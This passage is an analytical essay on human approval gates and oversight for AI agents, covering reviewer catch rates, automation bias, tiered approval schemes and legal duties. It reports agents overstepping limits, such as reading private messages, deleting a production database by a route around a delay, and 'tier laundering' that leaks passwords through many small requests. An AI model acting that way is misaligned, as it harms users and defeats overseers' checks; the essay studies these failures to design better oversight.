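Other figures make fatigue more plausible. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, so they don't approve everything they see (though they may reject a plan without a mistake because they prefer another approach). 62% of users have at some point turned off approval requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with approvals switched off.

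Some requests are also nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

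Treating past approvals as a sign of what users want is also risky. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examined how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue. A system that learned from a tired user's approvals would ask for approval even less often.

### Catch rates on known mistakes

Finding out whether reviewers are careless requires showing them actions known to be bad and counting how many they stop. Several recent experiments did this, or something close to it.

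Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code in an artificial project. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for.

Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and send. This task is close to an approval gate for an irreversible action. Four of the replies contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to handle the errors properly.

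In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company were asked whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Half of its answers were wrong.

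In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people who don't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

| Study | Items that were wrong | Wrong items caught |
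|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 14% (143 of 1,053) |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 replies | 25–35% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 of 6 tasks, with no warning | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 4 of 8 answers | 54% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 actions | 60% |

The catch rates tend to be lower where the mistakes were rarer. The tasks differ too much to prove a link, but somebody who has just approved forty harmless commands plausibly expects the next one to be harmless too. Dangerous requests are probably rarer still in ordinary use, which would lower real catch rates. But real users risk losing their own files, while Anthropic's testers had nothing at stake.

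Yan's 60% catch rate depends on what counts as a mistake. Of the 34 people, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many users would welcome. Excluding that action raises the rate to 68%. More worryingly, 12 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, the same number that let it buy $12 of travel insurance. Perhaps the timesheet seemed worthless to them, but there is no sign here that people automatically check an action more carefully because it is permanent.

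### A person behind an automated check

Anthropic ran the same dangerous commands through auto mode, an automated check that decides which of the agent's actions can go ahead. Auto mode stopped 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. It also gives no matching figure for how many harmless commands auto mode would have stopped. Still, the gap between 14% and 89% is far too large for a modest bias to explain.

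The results also give a rough estimate of how often people miss what a model has already missed, which the research on correlated errors left open. Auto mode let through 116 of the commands, and the testers stopped six of those. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. Adding the testers' review to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

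These testers approved nearly everything, so a careful person would surely add more protection than they did. But a company can't assume that having a person review commands after an automated check adds much protection, at least if the person sees only the same command the check saw.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

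### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. To measure this bias, researchers need to know what a person would have decided without the suggestion.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated again after seeing an AI system's prediction. Their estimates improved overall, but the researchers measured an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert was right alone but switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which the study can't rule out because nobody repeated the task without the AI. On average, the AI's prediction influenced the final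 estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Someone reviewing the actions of an agent that has been right all week is in a similar position.

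People also follow wrong suggestions because correcting them takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. Approval gates have the same problem, because approving a request takes one click and lets the task continue, while refusing it leaves the user with an unfinished task.

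Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed earlier experiments and counted nine that found it and four that didn't. Those four all gave experts tasks that suited their work, while many of the others used online workers with no stake in the result. This is a fair objection to the results from Anthropic's testers and Yan's volunteers, but it applies less to the doctors and radiologists, who were doing something close to their normal jobs and still let most of the errors through.

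### Volume, time and explanations

Anthropic's testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue, although testers who clicked quickly may have reached 50 requests more often, which could explain some of the drop.

Asking people less often doesn't automatically make them more careful. Yan let a second group set standing rules for kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, with the options "allow", "ask" and "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which reduced requests from 18 to about 11. Yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, against 40% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Part of the difference may be because people who had chosen "never" for a kind of action weren't asked about it. But even counting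 the actions their rules blocked, this group stopped only 40% of the overreaching actions. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment is a poor test of fatigue.

The people in Yan's first group spent about eight seconds on each decision. More time seems to help, but the evidence isn't very clear. Participants in the programming study spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, but some of the extra time must have gone into making the fix. In the tumour experiment, a time limit didn't make automation bias more frequent, but with the limit the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors.

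Reviewers can't easily tell when they need more time, either. In 34 of the 43 programming tasks where people missed the mistake, they rated their confidence in the finished program at four or five out of five. Familiarity with AI agents made no measurable difference to how many mistakes people fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people.

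Better explanations have helped reviewers only a little so far. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that listed each task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met and pointed out the agent's assumptions. People who spotted a wrong answer did so faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the reported averages imply that the gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers.

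They also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. One likely reason is that the display relied on the agent's own record. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

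Feedback looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three programs had performed, after which the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may account for some of the increase, since every participant received the feedback.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the hidden mistake. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied a lot in difficulty.

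### Twice as many code changes to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. After ten months, the number of proposed code changes to review had risen from 21 per developer per month to 44.

The number of human reviewers grew much more slowly, so each had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

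In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 surveyed reviewers said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code by June 2026 as they had on code in early 2024. Comments on other code also fell, to 46% of the earlier rate, so the extra volume may be reducing the attention reviewers give to all code.

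Yet at the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that developers later reverted (cancelled by restoring the earlier code) did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The lost human review may have been catching few problems, or automated review may have caught the same ones. If so, the company saved a lot of time without missing many more problems.

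A flat revert rate can't establish this, for the same reason that a court's reversal rate can't show how many judgments were wrong. Developers can only revert faults that someone notices, and with fewer people reading the code, they may have noticed a smaller share of a larger number of faults. They may also fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues accept these limits and claim only that quality did not drop suddenly.

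The result is most useful for changes that are easy to undo. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so a company can review a change lightly and restore the old version if something breaks, as long as somebody is watching for problems. But restoring the old code doesn't bring back customer records that the faulty version deleted or recall emails it sent.

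## Setting the level of review for each kind of action

A review is worth doing when the loss it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

p × c × L > T + D + (1 − p) × f × S

On the left, p is the chance that the action is wrong, c is the reviewer's catch rate, and L is the unrecoverable loss. On the right, T is the cost of the reviewer's time and D is the loss from the delay. The last term covers good actions that the reviewer stops by mistake, where f is the share of good actions stopped and S is the loss from stopping each one.

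Suppose the tennis club's agent asks to delete last year's payment records. The club has no backup, and without the records it could no longer claim $2,000 in fees. If 2% of such requests are wrong and the treasurer catches 60% of the wrong ones, checking a request prevents an average loss of $24 (0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000). Each check costs $5 (ten minutes of her time at $30 an hour) and the deletion can wait, so checking is worthwhile.

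A mistaken fee reminder might do only $5 of harm. Checking one reminder then prevents an average loss of 6 cents, which doesn't justify 30 seconds of the treasurer's time at a cost of 25 cents. But if she can check all twelve reminders in 30 seconds by reading the names beside the bank entries, she prevents an average loss of 72 cents, and the check is worth doing.

A reviewer's catch rate depends on what else they have to check. Anthropic's testers stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Adding a check on a harmless action can therefore make the reviewer worse at catching a dangerous one. A company that applies the formula to each action separately will leave out this effect and require too many checks.

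For a second reviewer, c should count only the wrong actions that the first reviewer misses and the second catches. Of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, people stopped six that the automated check had let through. At that rate, if one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a 30-second look costs 50 cents, the look pays for itself only if a dangerous command does at least about $88,000 of permanent damage. If people stopped half of the dangerous commands that the automated check missed, the threshold would be about $9,000.

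These inputs are mostly guesses, but losses from different actions vary so widely that rough guesses are often good enough. A bigger danger is that whoever pays for the review counts only their own losses. If an agent sends a member's bank details to a stranger, the member suffers most of the harm, and L has to include that harm.

### The value of waiting

Holding an action back is worth something in itself if somebody will learn more in the meantime. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions about land, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. An owner can develop a piece of land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know which use will turn out to be more valuable, but will know by the time of the later decision. Developing now gives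 up the chance to use that knowledge, and the chance has a value:

option value = E[max(keep, develop)] − max(E[keep], E[develop])

"Keep" and "develop" stand for the later benefits of each choice, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is what the owner gets by learning the facts before choosing, and the second is what the owner gets by choosing first. The difference is never negative, because knowing the facts can't make the best choice worse.

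The same calculation works for the club's old records. Suppose deleting them saves $20 in storage, but there is a 5% chance that the tax office will ask for them next month, and not having them would cost $300. Deleting them now gains $5 on average ($20 − 0.05 × $300), so a simple calculation favours deletion. If the treasurer waits a month and deletes them only if the tax office hasn't asked, she gains $19 on average (0.95 × $20). The option value of waiting is the $14 difference, far more than the extra dollar for a month's storage.

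This result holds even if the treasurer doesn't dislike risk, as long as she learns something while she waits. Fisher points out that postponing a decision gains nothing if the decision-maker will know no more later. A request that sits in a queue overnight is no safer in the morning unless somebody has checked it. The years on death row helped innocent prisoners largely because lawyers and others kept looking for evidence.

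Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. This assumption is often false for an agent's actions. A shop may be able to learn whether a new price list confuses customers only by publishing it. In that case, showing the list to a few customers first would be more useful than waiting.

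Not acting can have permanent effects too. The OECD points out that a policy's costs can be as irreversible as its benefits, for example when people invest in fishing boats that have no other use. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. But he warns that any choice, including regulation, can cause irreversible harm.

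Suppose an agent notices at 3 a.m. that an attacker is copying a customer database, and it asks to disconnect the database. That would cause an outage that somebody could end in the morning, but waiting for approval would let the attacker take more data, which nobody could get back. Acting immediately is therefore the cautious choice, and a rule that blocked every action until a person woke up would do more lasting harm.

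### Tiers proposed for AI agents

Applying the formula to every request would take longer than many of the reviews, so most schemes sort actions into tiers beforehand. Researchers, officials and company staff who met in Singapore in May 2026 concluded that people can't approve every step of a long task. They recommended human decisions at set points, based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring and batch review. Singapore's framework for agents lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

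The Singapore group also suggested relaxing the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. That is reasonable for common actions but risky for rare ones. If 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, a perfect record of 1,000 actions includes only about eight irreversible ones. An agent that got 31% of its irreversible actions wrong would still have a 5% chance of getting all eight right. Operators should therefore keep a separate record for each tier.

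*Agentic Accountability* (Bahidika, 2026) proposes four tiers based on stakes and reversibility. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has three similar tiers (*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*).

| What the agent may do | Bahidika | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Act, with a log | Low stakes and reversible | Low risk and reversible |
| Act and notify a person | Medium stakes; the person can revoke the action | Medium risk |
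| Act only after approval | High stakes or hard to reverse | High risk or irreversible |
| Not act, unless several people authorise it | Catastrophic or irreversible | No such tier |

Taken literally, Bahidika's top tier would stop an agent from sending any email by itself, because it counts emails as irreversible. In Bahidika's more sensible examples, a customer service agent can send a standard reply and notify somebody. This fits the decision rule, since a bad standard reply usually does little damage. But revoking the email doesn't help once the customer has read it, so acting and then notifying somebody works for messages only if the system delays sending them.

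Bahidika tested the tiers on 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that goes back to 1983. Of these, 121 fell in the lowest tier, nine in the second, six in the third and 41 (23%) in the top one. Bahidika thinks enforcing the top tier would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in 26 of the 41.

The pilot is weak evidence that the tiers would work, because Bahidika assigned them using the harm that each incident had already done and how independently the system had acted. A real gate has to choose a tier before anyone knows the outcome. The scoring rule also put every incident with actual harm in the top tier, so it was bound to find that the harmful incidents belonged there. Reversibility, half of the original framework, played no part. (The other 15 harmful incidents should also have been in the top tier under this rule, but the later analysis treats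 them as needing only a notification.)

Pairs of annotators agreed fairly well on the tiers, with scores of 0.58 to 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But only 15 of the 177 incidents were in the two middle tiers, and Waghmare and Sufi's reversibility labels were least reliable in the middle of their scale.

Bahidika's most useful contribution may be a name, "tier laundering", for the problem of low-tier steps that add up to a high-tier result. An agent might read a file of passwords once and then send out its contents in 25 small web requests. Bahidika's proposed detector counts recent changes, outside messages and sensitive reads, and looks for known patterns of misuse. It then gives each action the highest of three tiers:

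tier = max(the action's own tier, the tier of any matching pattern, tier 3 if a count is over its limit)

Bahidika hasn't tested the detector. Waghmare and Sufi's narrower session guard caught all 29 harmful actions in their test, so the general approach is promising. But the limits will be hard to set, because a bookkeeping agent that reads the customer list and sends 25 invoices may produce the same counts as one that is leaking passwords.

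AWS's more practical guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. It recommends fixed rules for choosing the level of approval, since a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the agent could be tricked into rating a dangerous request as safe. A standing approval should cover one command or resource, never a whole type of action. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action, though the stolen database example shows that blocking isn't always safe.

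One of the two Amazon pages lets an agent make low-risk, reversible changes alone, while the other requires a reviewer for any low-risk action that writes something. Under the decision rule, the first approach is better as long as somebody can actually undo the change and is likely to notice a mistake.

### Legal duties, and who gets the blame

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

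Article 14 requires a form of layered review for biometric identifications, such as face matches. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second reviewer can easily end up just agreeing with the first. But the law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do some of the most serious harm.

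These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that a delay received final approval on June 29, 2026. The rules will now take effect on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

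Article 14 also fits agents poorly, because the Act sorts whole systems by their purpose, while a single agent can take both trivial and irreversible actions. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) class recruitment agents as high-risk but don't include coding agents in that category. So Article 14 probably wouldn't have covered the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. They add that the Act doesn't define "agent" and the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

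Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that a company that builds a high-risk system must design it for oversight, but a company that uses it has few explicit duties to carry out that oversight. They also object to stop buttons and rollbacks, because an automatic shutdown works only if its designers foresaw what should trigger it. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

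*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a similar split in the duties concerning automation bias. The bias arises at the company using the system, but only the company that built the system has to make overseers aware of the bias.

The overseer may also be blamed for a mistake that nobody in that position could have caught. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) reports a warning from Melanie Fink, a professor of European law there, that civil servants can be formally accountable for decisions made with AI while lacking the time or understanding to influence them. Fink calls this setting the human up for failure. She thinks people are poor at double-checking an AI system's accuracy but can do other useful things, such as listening to the person affected.

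*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who reviews 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves freezes on customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 96 seconds for each proposal. The paper calls this reviewer a "moral crumple zone", Elish's (2019) term for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure without the information or authority to prevent it. It also argues that under European or Indian data protection law, the company remains legally responsible for the freezes even though the reviewer approved them.

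### Seven rules from the court record

The courts' experience suggests seven rules for approval gates. Each rests on a condition that may or may not hold for AI agents.

A reviewer should judge the action itself as well as the procedure behind it. Appeal courts mostly asked whether a trial had followed the rules, and Garrett found no clear sign that they reversed innocent people's convictions more often than other people's. The lesson applies to agents because they too can follow a correct procedure and produce a wrong result. The PocketOS agent, for example, used a valid access token and a command that the hosting company's system accepted. Software can check permissions, so the reviewer can ask whether anyone should delete the database at all. That question is usually easier to settle than guilt, because the facts are recent and on file.

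Reviewers also need to be able to gather new evidence, as North Carolina's innocence commission did in Henry McCollum's case. This matters when the record is incomplete or false, and the only description of what an agent is about to do is often one the agent wrote. AWS recommends giving the reviewer the agent's reasoning, the likely effects and the history of its actions. That helps, but the treasurer should also be able to open the bank statement herself. Checking it takes minutes instead of seconds, so it is practical for only a few actions.

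With agents, the system can only partly hide earlier verdicts, because a request already implies that the agent has judged the action to be right. It can still hide what an automated check or another reviewer decided, and it could ask the treasurer which members haven't paid before showing her the agent's list. The experiments with nurses, radiologists and circuit board inspectors give good reason to expect some benefit, though they all involved other kinds of work.

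Some of the Indiana jurors eased their doubts by telling themselves that the judge would decide. To avoid this, one named person should answer for each irreversible action, and that person needs enough time, information and power to change the outcome. Naming the person who reviews 300 proposals a day would settle whom to blame, but it wouldn't prevent many mistakes. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested overseers who could choose from six, four, two or only one intervention. Having fewer choices didn't change how responsible they thought the AI or its developer was. So if overseers with fewer choices feel less responsible themselves, they don't seem to hold anyone else more responsible.

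An action should stay on hold while somebody examines a doubt about it, as an execution does during federal review. This works if waiting does little harm and the agent can't get around the hold. Most file deletions can wait a day, and the agent can often do other work in the meantime. But the PocketOS agent deleted the database by a route that the 48-hour delay didn't cover. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at a gateway that every request has to pass through, which would close that kind of gap.

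Actions that are serious but not final still need review. Exonerations became much rarer once prisoners no longer faced execution, although any innocent ones were still in prison. The same thing can happen with agents if the time for undoing a mistake runs out before anyone notices. For these actions, the loss in the decision rule is:

L = cost of undoing the action + P(nobody notices in time) × full loss

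Suppose the club's deleted records go to a trash folder first, and there is a one in four chance that nobody notices a wrong deletion before the folder empties. L is then about $500, so a ten-minute check costs $5 and prevents $6 of loss on average. A reminder to look in the folder a few days before it empties would be cheaper and might work just as well.

The last rule is to measure catch rates with planted errors. An agent's operator can mix known bad requests in with the real ones, as long as the program discards them whatever the reviewer decides. Courts can't test judges this way because they can't stage a false murder conviction. If a reviewer stops 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 74%. Planting one request each working day would produce 50 in ten weeks.

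The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who stops every crude deletion may still miss a wrong account number. Planting errors also makes bad requests more common, which may keep reviewers alert. The operator should keep planting them, since reviewers might otherwise catch a smaller share of errors than was measured.

### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

When an AI agent asks for approval to act, nobody has the job of looking for mistakes, as a defence lawyer does in court. A company could ask a second AI model to argue against each action, but leading models tend to make the same mistakes, and a reviewer may soon ignore objections that appear every time. Without a defence lawyer's scrutiny, a review will probably catch fewer mistakes than a court would with the same effort.

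Courts also have few cases and a lot of time, while a busy agent can make more requests in an hour than American states impose death sentences in a year. The court record is therefore most useful for the few actions that deserve a thorough investigation. Experiments with people supervising agents are better evidence for quick checks of many actions.

Death sentences and agent actions also differ in how often they are wrong. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions and stops 5% of good ones. If 68% of decisions are wrong, as the reversal rate for death sentences might suggest, 96% of the reviewer's stops are correct. That falls to 11% if only 1% of decisions are wrong, which seems more plausible for an agent's actions. Reviewers whose objections are usually mistaken may learn to stop objecting, so the people they interrupt need to know that some false alarms are normal.

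In some ways, agents' actions are easier to study and review than capital cases. Researchers can show the same request to twenty people, tell half of them what an earlier reviewer decided, and compare the results, whereas a court usually decides a case under only one set of conditions. Agents can also leave a log of every tool call, while much of what happened before a murder trial may never be on record. But a log doesn't record every consequence, and it is less trustworthy if the agent can edit it.

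The most important difference between executions and AI actions is that designers can make some AI actions reversible. For example, a hosting company can keep deleted data for 48 hours. If people notice 80% of wrong deletions in that time, the delay prevents as much permanent loss as a reviewer who catches 80% of them, and it doesn't block any good deletions. It therefore makes sense to look for a way to undo an action before assigning somebody to review it.

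### One day with 10,000 actions

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would take about 83 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. At the rate in Anthropic's data, about 80 of the actions would be irreversible. Reviewing each of those for ten minutes would take about 13 hours, which two people could manage in a day.

To compare the results, we assume that 1% of actions are wrong, which means 80 mistakes among the 8,000 irreversible actions over 100 days. We also assume that people catch 14% of wrong actions in the quick review, as Anthropic's testers did, and 60% in the longer one. The 60% is a guess, though some experiments have found similar rates with much less time.

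| Arrangement | Hours a day | Wrong irreversible actions let through in 100 days (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on every action | 83 | 69 |
| 10 minutes on each irreversible action | 13 | 32 |
| The same, with a second reviewer | 27 | 16 |
| One reviewer, but 10 of the 80 daily irreversible actions have the wrong label | 12 | 38 |
| The same, with half of the mistakes among those 10 | 12 | 56 |

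(The third row assumes moderate dependence between the two reviewers.)

Reviewing only the irreversible actions takes less than a sixth of the time needed to review every action quickly, and lets through fewer than half as many permanent mistakes. But the quick review would also stop about 14 wrong reversible actions a day, which is useful if nobody would otherwise notice them in time.

The fourth row shows what happens when the system wrongly labels ten irreversible actions a day as reversible, so that nobody reviews them. If these actions are no riskier than the others, the number of mistakes let through rises only from 32 to 38. But the system probably mislabels the actions it understands least, and those may well go wrong most often. If half of all mistakes are among the mislabeled actions, 56 get through.

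A single wrong label can also cost more than selective review saves in a day. If review costs $60 an hour, reviewing only the irreversible actions saves about $4,200 a day compared with reviewing everything. Suppose one of the mislabelled actions is a request to delete a database worth $1 million. If there is a 1% chance that the request is wrong, reviewing it would have prevented an average loss of $6,000.

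Labelling reversible actions as irreversible is the safer mistake, but there are so many reversible actions that even a low error rate adds many hours of review. If the system mislabels 1% of the 9,920 reversible actions, reviewers get 99 extra requests and their work more than doubles, to about 30 hours. At 10%, the work takes 179 hours, more than twice as long as a quick look at every action.

The company can save some time by applying the decision rule within the irreversible group. A ten-minute review costs $10, so with these error and catch rates it pays for itself only if a wrong action loses more than about $1,700. Most customer emails would lose far less than that if they were wrong. If 60 of the 80 irreversible actions are routine emails, reviewing only the other 20 takes just over three hours.

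Checking the labels would be a good use of the time saved. Somebody who spends two hours a day looking at 120 random actions labelled reversible has only about an 11% chance each day of finding one of the ten mislabelled ones. But a wrong label usually affects every request of the same kind, so checking each kind of request is quicker than sampling at random. At five minutes per tool, checking all 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi labelled would take about 45 hours. The company would then need to recheck a tool only when it gained a new option or somebody connected it to something new.
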